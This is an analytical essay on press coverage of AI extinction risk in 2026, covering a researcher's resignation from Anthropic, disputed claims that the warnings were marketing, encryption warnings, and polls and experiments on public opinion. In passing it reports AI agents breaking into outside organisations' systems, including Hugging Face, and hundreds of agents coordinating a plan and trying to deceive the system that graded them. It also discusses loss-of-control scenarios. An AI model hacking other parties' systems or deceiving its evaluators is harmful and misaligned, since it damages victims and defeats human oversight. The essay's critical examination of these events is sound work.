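The International AI Safety Report 2026 is the nearest thing to an official scientific position. Over 30 governments backed it, and more than 100 experts helped write it, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. The experts concluded that AI systems show early signs of some of the abilities that loss of control would require, but not at a level that would make it possible. They also reported wide disagreement among experts about how likely it is in future. The report came out in February, so it does not cover the summer's incidents, and it summarises existing research without adding new tests.

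Bengio is among the scientists who warn of extinction, so critics may suspect that he influenced the result. Even if he did, he did not push it far towards his own view, because most sceptics would accept the conclusion about present systems.

Bareis and colleagues doubt that the academic literature can support much more than that. Many of the 81 papers they reviewed define AI by comparison with people, as a rival that will eventually win. One assumes that AI will develop motives when it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Bareis and colleagues ask whether such fears are "wishful worries", a phrase they borrow for problems that would be nice to have compared with those we do have. They want researchers to spend less time on the worst imaginable outcome and more on who owns AI and where people already use it.

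Their examples are damaging, but they chose weak arguments to criticize. They included only peer-reviewed articles, which ruled out books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, although they acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. Carlsmith's argument does not require AI to be conscious or to know that it can die, so most of their objections do not apply to it.

Their account of the politics is also doubtful in places. They write that ties between Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and JD Vance helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policy, but Vance and a16z, the firm Andreessen co-founded, have both criticised talk of AI's dangers.

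In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi examines the stronger opposing claims, those of Yudkowsky and Soares and of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself and escapes control. Both depend on a chain of events that the mathematician I. J. Good began to describe in 1965, in which machines design better machines until they far exceed human ability. El Louadi argues that sixty years later nobody has observed what this chain requires, such as sustained self-improvement or a lethal conflict of goals that people can't correct. He thinks a speculative boom in AI investment has inflated the idea, which mainly distracts the public from surveillance and from the concentration of computing power in a few companies.

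He is right that the central events have not happened, and people who predict near-certain doom within a decade should give the public more than an argument that those events could happen. But his evidence ends in 2025, and some of what he thought was missing has since become harder to rule out. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents divided up work, pursued a plan over several days and tried to deceive the system that graded them. The plan failed and did not involve self-improvement, but the episode makes it unsafe to argue that AI lacks a dangerous ability just because nobody has seen it yet.

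A deeper problem with his objection is that survival so far is weak evidence against a warning about the future. To rebut Carlsmith, whose forecast runs to 2070, he needs to show that one of the six steps is much less likely than it looks.

### Extinction as a hazard to report

Newspapers rightly cover a hurricane before it reaches land. Extinction from AI may now have warning signs too, because observed failures, with a documented victim, match what people who feared losing control of AI had described in general terms beforehand. Storm forecasters can check how often warning signs came before a disaster, but nobody can do that for extinction from AI.

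The strongest reason to treat extinction as a hazard worth reporting is that the stakes are enormous and there is modest evidence of the risk. The argument that AI could cause extinction has no obvious error, many researchers took it seriously before the press did, and the incidents of 2026 make at least one of its steps easier to believe. The strongest reason against is that every estimate of the probability depends on judgements no one has been able to test, so a headline that gives a single percentage makes the estimate seem better founded than it is.

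The evidence supports reporting as fact that AI agents attacked Hugging Face. It also supports reporting that future systems might escape control, as a possibility on which informed people disagree. It does not support any date for human extinction.

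## The extinction headlines of September 2026

By the end of August 2026, detailed accounts of AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers were public. The extinction headlines appeared about two weeks later, after a 27-year-old mathematician left his job.

### From a resignation to the evening news

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for three years, mostly at OpenAI and for the last four months at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model first learns from huge quantities of text, images and code. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...".

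Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on controlling future systems, backed Coxon within minutes and put the risk of extinction over the next ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to *How would AI actually kill us all?*, a Wall Street Journal explainer carried by Mint. The Journal published Coxon's warning the same day, and CNN interviewed him. Axios, WIRED, Fox News and MS NOW soon did too.

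| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind of news |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 30 July | Hugging Face reports a break-in, OpenAI admits its agents did it, and Anthropic discloses three intrusions by its own models | Incidents |
| 26 August | Outside investigators publish their account of the Hugging Face attack | Evidence about an incident |
| Late August | Joe Benton leaves Anthropic's safety team for METR | A resignation |
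| 8 September | Coxon resigns, and Hubinger gives his odds | Testimony and forecasts |
| 9 September | Geoffrey Hinton tells the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's odds are "not unreasonable" | Opinion about a forecast |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls in an essay for slower development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agrees | Policy proposals |
| 14 September | President Trump calls the warnings a "hoax", and the American networks' evening newscasts treat the subject as the top story | Political reaction |

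Estimates of the views on Coxon's posts grew from 125 million to more than 170 million. X counts a view when a post appears on somebody's screen, so these figures measure how widely the platform spread the warning, not how many people read it. Wikipedia traffic is a better sign of interest. The Journal reported, in an article that the Hindustan Times republished, that Wikipedia's page on existential risk from AI had a record level of traffic, more than ten times the usual amount. Nate Soares's publisher told him that he had sold more books that Wednesday than he usually does in a week. Some of those readers may have been sceptics who were curious about the warning.

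### What was new on 8 September

Neither the incidents nor the argument was new. Coxon had first met the argument at school in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, according to the Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, another Journal article. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian account of a New York Times essay, reports that about six months earlier the entrepreneur Matt Shumer had published a viral warning that opened by asking readers to think of February 2020.

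Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers among his colleagues choose moderate words for the press but in private express the same fear he does. He told WIRED that people inside Anthropic used the phrases "endgame" and "crunch time". Outsiders had heard AI researchers say such things before but could not know how common the talk was inside the companies.

Hubinger also wrote in his reply that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is not clearly on track to have one. This admission deserved more attention than his percentage, because finding such a plan is close to his job description, while nobody is well placed to know the odds of extinction. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), published the next morning on the technology site The Next Web, featured the missing plan prominently,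 but commentators mostly argued about the 10 per cent.

Coxon was worried about what the pressure to win would make AI companies do later. He did not reveal a hidden incident, a document or a test result. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* summarises his interview with Axios, in which he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. Supporters and critics both called him a whistleblower, but he rejects the word because he had disclosed no company secrets. He is right, and newspapers that used it gave readers the impression that he had exposed wrongdoing.

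His resignation was therefore good evidence that some people who build AI are frightened, but only slight evidence about whether they should be. Readers of the Journal's coverage could easily confuse the two. It published Coxon's statement that AI's builders think it could kill everyone, and a few days later it reported that the belief that AI will cause human extinction is a "fringe opinion among industry experts". Both can be true, because the first is about what could happen and the second is about what will. Few AI researchers in the large 2023 survey expected extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, but many thought it possible, and their median estimate of its probability was 5 per cent.

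The Journal attributes the size of the reaction partly to what had built up before it, including the Hugging Face attack, protests against data centres and fears about jobs. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the reaction began with Coxon rather than with Benton, who left the same company a couple of weeks earlier and later wrote on X that "we may not survive this". Luck probably played a part, and so did Coxon's use of vivid images, which suits television. A columnist in Fox News' *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) noted his gift for sound bites and quoted him asking viewers to imagine a million drones suddenly activating all over the world.

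### One man and many interviews

Six news organisations interviewed Coxon, but he was their only source for what he had seen. Other outlets then republished their work. The Hindustan Times and Mint carried articles from the Journal, Mint also retold the Axios interview, and a radio station in Maryland put the Fox News column on its website. Someone who saw the story in all these places might reasonably have thought that journalists everywhere were reaching the same conclusion.

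The number of independent sources differs for each claim in the coverage.

| Claim | Who could know | Support by mid-September |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems | Developers, victims and investigators | Logs, a victim's account and an outside investigation, all published before the wave |
| People at the leading laboratories fear extinction | Their employees | Coxon, Hubinger, Benton and earlier surveys of researchers |
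| AI could kill everyone by 2030 | Nobody yet | Forecasts that rest on many of the same arguments |

Hubinger is a useful witness for the second claim because he was stating his own belief and still worked for the company that Coxon had criticised. But these witnesses come from a small community. Coxon and Benton were on the same British team of six at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a third member of that team also went to work for an AI laboratory. After university, Coxon spent time in London with the rationalist community, where fear of AI was a familiar subject long before ChatGPT. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be, though they may all have noticed the same danger in their jobs.

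Hinton's appearance on Newsnight added little, for a different reason. He had been giving odds of 10 to 20 per cent before Coxon became known, so he was repeating an old opinion when he endorsed Hubinger's figure.

Reassurances need the same check. An executive coach told the Journal that none of the dozen or so chief executives he spoke to at a Bay Area event took the threat to humanity seriously. He thinks this is because they see AI's mistakes up close. Those mistakes are a reasonable basis for judging today's products, but they are little help in judging the future systems Coxon was talking about.

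### Where reports mixed incidents with forecasts

Some of the coverage was careful. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* printed Hubinger's caveat that current models are not an extinction threat and Coxon's statement to CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction." It also reported that Coxon thought current models could hack into infrastructure and do a lot of damage. The article thus distinguished the danger the two men thought was already present from the one they thought was coming.

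Other reports lost a distinction by shortening a quotation. Mint opened its article by quoting Coxon as saying that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but left out that he was describing what AI's builders believe until it gave the full sentence further down. Coxon shares that belief, so Mint did not misrepresent him much. But the cut turned a claim about other people's opinions, which Hubinger could confirm, into an unverifiable claim about the future.

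Coxon also gave different time frames for three different events. In his posts, he gave the end of the decade for extinction. He told the Journal that things could be "out of control already" by the end of 2027, and he told WIRED that his colleagues thought the next year or two would be decisive. These statements do not contradict each other, but an editor who wanted an alarming date could put the nearest one beside the word "extinction".

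Coxon himself made it harder to tell an incident from a forecast. He told CNN that OpenAI's agents had hacked another company's systems "entirely of their own accord". The agents did choose the target themselves, but OpenAI had set them a hacking test and switched off some of its protections. Any reporter could have found these facts in OpenAI's own account, and a sentence stating them would have made the incident sound less like a spontaneous rebellion.

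Some critics were no more precise. Bode writes that the press falsely told the public that software had gained human-level awareness, and describes Coxon's main concern as software having already "gone sentient". The posts and interviews quoted here don't mention sentience. Coxon fears that a future system will be able to outsmart people, which would not require sentience. Bode's claim that Coxon offered "zero evidence" for his warning is also too strong, because Coxon cited the summer's incidents, although they are poor evidence for a deadline.

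### A wave without a count

Nobody seems to have published a count of the articles or broadcast minutes that the extinction warnings received that month. The closest substitutes come from critics of the coverage. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, written for the conservative Media Research Center, Bonilla (2026) called the subject the "consensus top story" on the networks' evening newscasts of 14 September. He accused ABC and NBC of echoing hysterical fears but thought CBS let viewers decide. Graham (2026), in *BROADCAST BIAS*, made a similar charge and named three well-known presenters. Both pieces give examples of alarmed television coverage, but neither gives a figure to compare with an earlier month.

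In Sweden, Dagens PS's *Domedagen är AI-branschens bästa säljargument* informally estimates that about a third of the headlines in those weeks concerned AI, based on its writer's morning look through 50 to 80 news sites. He adds that half of them said AI would take our jobs, savings and lives, while the other half said it couldn't count the letters in "strawberry". If he is roughly right, AI coverage was heavy, but only about half of it was alarming.

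Nobody can calculate R, the growth in stories divided by the growth in events, without counts of both. Even a high R would not show whether the press overreacted in September or had neglected the danger all summer and caught up in a single week.

The wave of coverage began with a statement rather than a new incident, and news organisations enlarged it by interviewing the same person and reporting each other's reactions. That makes it media hype by Vasterman's neutral definition. Coxon's resignation also served as a key event, because it gave reporters a new reason to return to the July break-ins.

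Some people took the amount of coverage itself as evidence of danger, although most of the stories led back to a few posts on X. A pastor in Miami told the Journal that one of his worship leaders had said, "This feels next level because it's everywhere in the press now". The Fox News columnist did not accuse most journalists of joining the doomsayers, but he thought "the sheer volume of coverage has fueled the sense of an impending crisis".

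The press was never unanimous. The National Memo's *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'* collects the responses of Sean Hannity, Laura Ingraham, Ben Shapiro and other conservative hosts, who dismissed the warnings after Trump's posts of 14 September. A moral panic is supposed to involve a broad consensus, but the country's most powerful politician and several of its best-known broadcasters disagreed with the warnings. The hosts' reasoning was still poor. They argued that the fear of AI must be false because it resembles the fear of climate change, but the planet has warmed.

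### The claim that the warnings were marketing

Many columnists attributed the timing of the warnings to Anthropic's upcoming public share sale, which Dagens PS expected to be the largest in history, at a valuation of more than $2 trillion. The Dagens PS columnist compares Hubinger's 10 per cent to a stockbroker's price target. He writes that in both cases the precision is the sales pitch, and that the media, including him, fall for it every time. Hubinger's figure was rather vague, however, since he said "more than" 10 per cent.

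Serazio makes the more careful version of the argument, that a warning can advertise AI without anyone intending it. On this view, the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and people who believe a technology could end civilisation will readily believe it can answer their emails. A writer on persuasion goes further in a column for Mint, suggesting that the companies' publicists know frightening stories attract more attention than cheerful ones. He argues that by admitting their products' faults first, the companies present themselves as best placed to protect everyone else.

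Some of the facts don't fit this account. Coxon named OpenAI and Anthropic and wrote that neither was acting responsibly, although the Mint columnist says that the people shaping the story avoid blaming any specific company, which protects the share offerings. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. That covers only Anthropic, however, and Bode thinks Coxon had already made a small fortune in the industry. On the day Altman joined the call for slower development, he also announced that OpenAI would delay its own offering until 2027.

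Serazio himself gives two pieces of evidence against the simplest version of the claim. The open letter of March 2023 used much the same language as Coxon three and a half years earlier, before hundreds of billions of dollars of further investment. If people were saying the same things before these offerings were in prospect, the offerings can't be the main reason they say them. Serazio also studied more than seventy recent television advertisements for AI and found that they promised efficiency and help for entrepreneurs. AI companies apparently don't choose to talk about extinction in advertisements, where they control every word. But a story that would put off television viewers might attract investors.

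The main reply, made by Kantrowitz in Big Technology, is that politicians then demanded hearings and data-centre pauses, which threaten the companies' income. This is a strong argument against the idea that the warnings were ordinary advertising. It is weaker against the suspicion that the companies want rules that would hurt their rivals more than themselves, since such rules could be worth the lost income. Epelboin, a French writer on the politics of social media, suggests in *L'Humanité détruite par l'IA ?* (2026) that the alarm was meant to protect the American giants' closed models from Chinese models that anyone can download.

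Still, none of these columnists offers a document, a witness or an investor's account to show that a company planned the warnings. They have only a motive and a coincidence of dates. The coincidence is weak evidence because two companies were preparing to go public, so almost any alarming statement in the second half of 2026 would have come shortly before an offering.

### The communications firm

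There is better evidence that somebody helped to organise Coxon's interviews. According to Asianet Newsable, the technology and politics publication Pirate Wires spoke to two people familiar with the matter and saw an email in which the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September. The firm has worked for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and advised his institute. It has also worked for Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and advised an institute at Stanford University, so its clients are not only people who fear extinction.

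The report matters mainly because Coxon had answered "Not at all" when Bret Baier of Fox News asked him whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign. That answer is hard to reconcile with the email unless the firm was acting without his knowledge or he thought Baier was asking about his decision to resign. Neither he nor the firm immediately answered Pirate Wires' questions, and the firm does not publicly list him as a client.

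Coxon told the Journal that he had decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and others who had quit AI companies for advice. The Journal found that these people quickly amplified his statements, as did researchers at nonprofits, some of whose funders have links to effective altruism. Coxon said that nobody had expected his posts to spread as they did, and that a response of that size "is not the sort of thing anyone can manufacture".

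He is probably right about the size. A publicist can get somebody onto television, but hardly any publicists' clients reach 170 million views. The email concerns an interview on the day after the posts began to spread, so it is evidence that the firm helped sustain the attention, but not that the firm started it. The Journal's interview appeared on the day of the resignation, which suggests some planning, as one would expect from anybody who wants to resign in public.

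The Pirate Wires report gives readers a reason to be more careful with claims that rest only on Coxon's word. It is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous, and it did not dispute Coxon's claims about the risk.

### What a motive can show

If a dentist who is paid per filling says you have a cavity, you might sensibly get a second opinion, but you wouldn't learn that the tooth is healthy by ignoring the dentist.

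A source's motive matters less when others can confirm the claim. It hardly matters for the claim that AI agents broke into Hugging Face, because the company and outside investigators have confirmed it. It matters more for Coxon's claim that executives express fear in private, since the public can't listen to those conversations. Hubinger's statement gives Coxon's claim some support, although he works for a company that is about to sell shares.

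Coxon's sincerity is weak evidence for the forecast that AI could kill everyone by 2030. He may believe it completely and may have given up a good deal of money because of it, but that doesn't show he can predict the future. Critics who try to expose his motives and supporters who praise his sacrifice are both arguing about his character, while the forecast depends on steps like the six that Joe Carlsmith set out.

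The two camps also differ less in sincerity than each supposes, and a reader who ignored everyone with a stake in the debate would have very few people left to listen to. Kantrowitz notes that people who speak out can expect podcasts, book deals and jobs with campaign groups. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible, and his company would sell fewer chips in a slowdown.

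### Critics of the coverage, and those who thought it overdue

Philip Ball argues in Prospect that journalists defer to the people who make the technology, and one of his examples is Hinton's interview on Newsnight. When Hinton called Hubinger's figure reasonable, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball has a point, because she could have asked how anyone arrives at such a number. Hinton might well have repeated what he has told CNN, that anyone who gives one is making a wild guess.

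The linguist Emily Bender, whom Ball quotes, objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She argues that people from the industry get a respectful hearing whether they are hopeful or terrified, while everyone else is ignored or labelled a sceptic. Coxon's case supports her. His experience was in training models, and a former colleague described him as a "normal researcher" with typical concerns. That made him a good source on how fast the models are improving and on what his colleagues say to one another. It gave him no special knowledge of how governments, armies and other companies would respond to a dangerous AI, and any forecast of extinction depends partly on a guess about those responses.

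But drawing on more kinds of expertise, as Bender proposes, would not necessarily have made the coverage calmer. A computer security specialist might have been more alarmed than Coxon about the hacking and less alarmed about 2030.

Prévost (2026), in *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, was blunter, calling the week a journalistic failure and a moment of media panic that delighted the industry. Bode complained that the press took the word of someone who had been at Anthropic for only four months, which is true but leaves out his longer period at OpenAI. He also complained that no journalist had asked Coxon how he voted, but the answer would have told readers nothing about AI. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, made the mildest and perhaps the fairest criticism, that the coverage leaves readers "uncomfortably short on answers". The Fox News columnist explains that if the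 experts can't agree on how serious the threat is, reporters who normally cover politics or war have little hope of settling it.

People who had worried about AI for years thought the attention was late. Soares told the Journal that his message "never broke containment until now". Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the safety nonprofit Palisade Research, received several individual donations in two days, including one for $40,000. He also received a message from an ex-girlfriend saying this was exactly what he had been saying for years. Daniel Roher, whose documentary about AI risk had a mixed reception in March, began to get calls from friends and family asking how worried they should be. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who had already proposed more oversight of AI, said two parents had approached him at his daughter's hockey match to ask what was going on.

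All of these people had something to gain from the attention, but some of the consequences were useful whatever one thinks about extinction, because they were precautions against ordinary failures. A manager at the security company Quest Software said that customers who had once assumed nobody would attack them were now preparing to be hacked. Staff at Ketryx, which makes compliance software for medical devices, decided to review all of their risk-management systems. Lennard argues that talk of doom distracts people from harms that already exist. In these two cases it seems to have had the opposite effect, though two anecdotes can't show how it affects the public as a whole.

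The critics and the people who thought the attention was overdue are partly talking about different stories. Hundreds of AI agents attacked a company in July, which arguably deserved more public attention before a resignation led to the coverage. The percentage and the date received too much attention.

### The encryption warnings

In late November the press took up another alarming but much narrower claim about AI. Scott Aaronson, a prominent theoretical computer scientist, wrote that he was almost certain, from several reliable sources, that AI laboratories were holding back at least one bombshell in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank payments and private messages secret. The Guardian reported his view on 28 November, and Ynet's *פריצות הדרך והחשש הדרמטי*, an Israeli account of that report, makes clear how little anyone knew. AI might have found a new way to break encryption,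 or it might have proved that no such method exists, which would be good news. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey cautioned that even a breakthrough would not necessarily bring chaos the next day.

The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy told the BBC that he found it suspicious that no AI company was discussing the central problem of encryption. He suggested that one of them might have solved it and that everyone was keeping quiet. But companies would also say nothing if they had not solved it, so their silence is weak evidence.

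Much of today's encryption relies on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two very large prime numbers in an instant, but it would need an impractical amount of time to find them from their product. Experts have long expected powerful quantum computers, which do not exist yet, to make this much easier, so governments have been asking organisations to switch to "post-quantum" methods designed to resist them. In *Digital security*, the computer scientist Mario Gongora explains the newer fear that AI might find a mathematical shortcut that works on existing computers. He stresses that nobody has confirmed this. On 30 November Anthropic announced a theoretical advance against some of the post-quantum methods, but using it would still require an extraordinarily powerful quantum computer.

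On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged organisations to upgrade their encryption systems faster. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that, according to the agency, leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some cryptographic systems in current use. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Apple, supported the NSA in a joint statement. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, which was one of the eight, wrote that he had been briefed on something he couldn't yet describe and that people should not ignore it. Sabin and Olson's (2026) report for Axios quoted him in its headline, *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it*.

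In a second official statement, the NSA and two other American agencies said that recent advances did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. The two assessments are largely compatible, although The Korea Times' *Big Tech sounds encryption alarm as AI fuels cryptosecurity fears* (2026) calls them conflicting. A threat can be significant without being immediate or widespread, and moving the world's computers to new encryption takes years, so officials have to begin before the old encryption fails. The newspaper also reports that the NSA said the AI companies' discoveries posed a significant threat, whereas the agency actually said that they did so alongside existing concerns about quantum computing.

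Other outlets were less accurate. Tangermann (2026), in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, attributes to the agency a claim it did not make. A discovery can weaken a system slightly, or only in theory, without breaking it, and Tangermann notes that no AI company has publicly announced such a breakthrough. By contrast, Tom's Guide's *Are your iPhone messages and bank accounts still safe?* told readers that there was no public evidence that AI had broadly broken everyday encryption.

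As in September, many stories had few sources. The AI companies had told the NSA about the discoveries, then endorsed the NSA, and had also briefed Prince. Again, some people stood to gain. Shares in two large security firms rose more than 13 per cent in early trading on the day after the announcement, while bitcoin, which depends on encryption, fell to its lowest price in two years. But the NSA has no shares to sell and employs its own codebreakers, who can presumably check the mathematics, so it is a stronger second source than any in the September stories about extinction.

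A sceptical columnist for TechCentral.ie responded sensibly to both waves. He has seen no convincing evidence that superintelligent AI will wipe out life on earth, and he thinks companies have learned to use doom as a selling point. But he doesn't dismiss the security warnings or treat every prediction as propaganda. He is less convincing when he connects AI with recent official advice to British citizens to store water and tinned beans and to open a second bank account. He cites no official who made that connection, and months of AI stories had made it easy to imagine.

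The great advantage of the encryption warning is that people can check it. If AI has found a way to reverse the calculations behind current encryption, somebody can eventually publish the two prime factors of a number that nobody had been able to factor, and anyone with a computer can multiply them to confirm the result. This test will still be possible after organisations switch to post-quantum encryption, because cryptographers can try the new attacks on the old codes. Britain's cybersecurity agency wants organisations to finish the early stages of the switch by January 2031, and its chief technology officer said that about 70 per cent of the country's internet traffic already had post-quantum protection. In the first days of December, neither the companies nor the NSA had published the discoveries, so outsiders could not yet tell whether the warning was exaggerated.

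## What coverage does to public opinion

Frightening stories don't necessarily frighten readers, so anyone who says the press produces a sense of crisis has to show that coverage changes what people believe, or at least what they care about. Polls alone can't separate the effect of the news from the effect of other events in the same period. Experiments can, but they usually measure the effect only for a few minutes after someone has read something.

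### Five headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, describe three online experiments from 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned participants to groups at random. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would read about different subjects in the same style.

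Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
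| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

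A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, about three would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted the p-values to make the threshold harder to pass.

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The increase was small, at 6 or 7 per cent of the five-point scale's range, but participants had read only five headlines. The headlines did not reliably reduce worry about present harms, and in February they increased it.

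The only evidence that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms came in May, when people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. The result just missed the significance threshold after adjustment, and the larger June experiment found a slight increase, so the May result was probably due to chance. But half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American, so Hoes and Gilardi never repeated the test in Britain.

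Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of present harms, which is odd because the end of humanity would surely matter more than a biased algorithm. Perhaps they did not take extinction literally, or gave high ratings to anything that sounded serious.

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Hoes and Gilardi balanced them for gender and ideology, but they were not a random sample of either country.

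Reading five headlines in a survey is also different from seeing coverage for weeks. King, Schneer and White (2017) got closer to real conditions by randomising the timing of real news stories. Newsrooms usually cover a subject because something has happened, and people might have discussed the event anyway. When the timing is random, an increase in discussion is much more likely to come from the coverage. Their study is the best field evidence that coverage affects public discussion. But people can discuss a danger without believing in it, as the broadcasters who mocked the September warnings did.

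Neither study shows what months of exposure do. Repeated warnings might add up, or people might get used to them. Small effects might create a crisis if they accumulated, but could hardly do so if they faded the same day.

### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Natasha Lennard's 2026 complaint was already familiar in 2023. That June, *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about AI doomsday, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes its claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

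This now looks doubtful as a claim about how individual readers think. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a press release about the experiments, Gilardi says that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". That is sensible advice, but participants in the experiments didn't have to choose between current and future risks. They could give both the highest rating, whereas newspapers and legislatures can address only a limited number of issues.

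*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but leaves open how extinction talk affects funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Researchers could test this by counting the hearings, grants and laws devoted to documented harms and to extinction risk before and after a burst of extinction stories.

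Extinction stories did not appear to distract Americans from other concerns about AI in 2026. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 per cent in February and March to 61 per cent in June and July. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes an Associated Press poll published on 16 September, two days after extinction led the evening news. In that poll, about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Concern might have risen faster without the extinction stories, but critics would need evidence for that.

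### One question since 2023

Our World in Data notes that comparable survey figures on AI over a long period are rare. The most useful series on extinction comes from the polling company YouGov, which asks how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov asked this twice in April 2023. MarketingProfs reports the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two more.

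| Interviews | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | 46% |
| 7 to 11 April 2023 | 1,000 US adult citizens | 46% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 1,110 US adults | 36% |
| March 2025 | US adults | 37% |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 1,112 US adult citizens | 43% |

Comparing only 2023 with 2025 would miss the drop between them. The first polls came just after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and Nirit Weiss-Blatt later noticed the public mood turning from threat towards opportunity. The drop therefore fits the idea that fear follows coverage, although it could have many causes. The recovery in 2025 is less certain than it looks, because the rise from March to June was 6 points and the margin of error on the difference between two of these smaller polls is nearly as large, given that each has a margin of up to about 4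 points.

The latest results divide sharply by politics. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with September 2026. The share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. YouGov's summary dates the later figures only as "today", so the interviews could have taken place before or after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September.

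Other evidence suggests that most of the change came before Coxon resigned. In June 2026, more than two months earlier, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that the share of liberal Democrats who were more concerned had risen from 45 per cent in 2023 to 63 per cent, while the share of conservative Republicans who were more concerned had fallen by 14 points. Pew's question is much broader than YouGov's, but the liberals in both surveys moved by almost the same amount.

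### How wording changes the answer

Several other polls in 2026 asked about AI and the fate of humanity. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes the magazine's own poll of American voters. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a poll that the research firm Public First conducted for Politico. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared at the end of September, and Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives its dates and sample. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* covers a late-winter poll. YouGov also asked a version of its own question that referred to "a technology" in general, apparently in the survey that its *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) documents.

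| Poll | Interviews in 2026 | Sample | Question, as reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 18 February to 1 March | 2,177 adult citizens | Concern that a technology will cause the end of the human race on Earth | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Fox News | 28 February to 2 March | 1,004 registered voters | Concern that AI will eventually take control of humans | 52% extremely or very concerned |
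| The Argument | 29 May to 3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico | 13 to 15 September | 2,064 adults | Size of the risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University | 24 to 27 September | 1,202 adults | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

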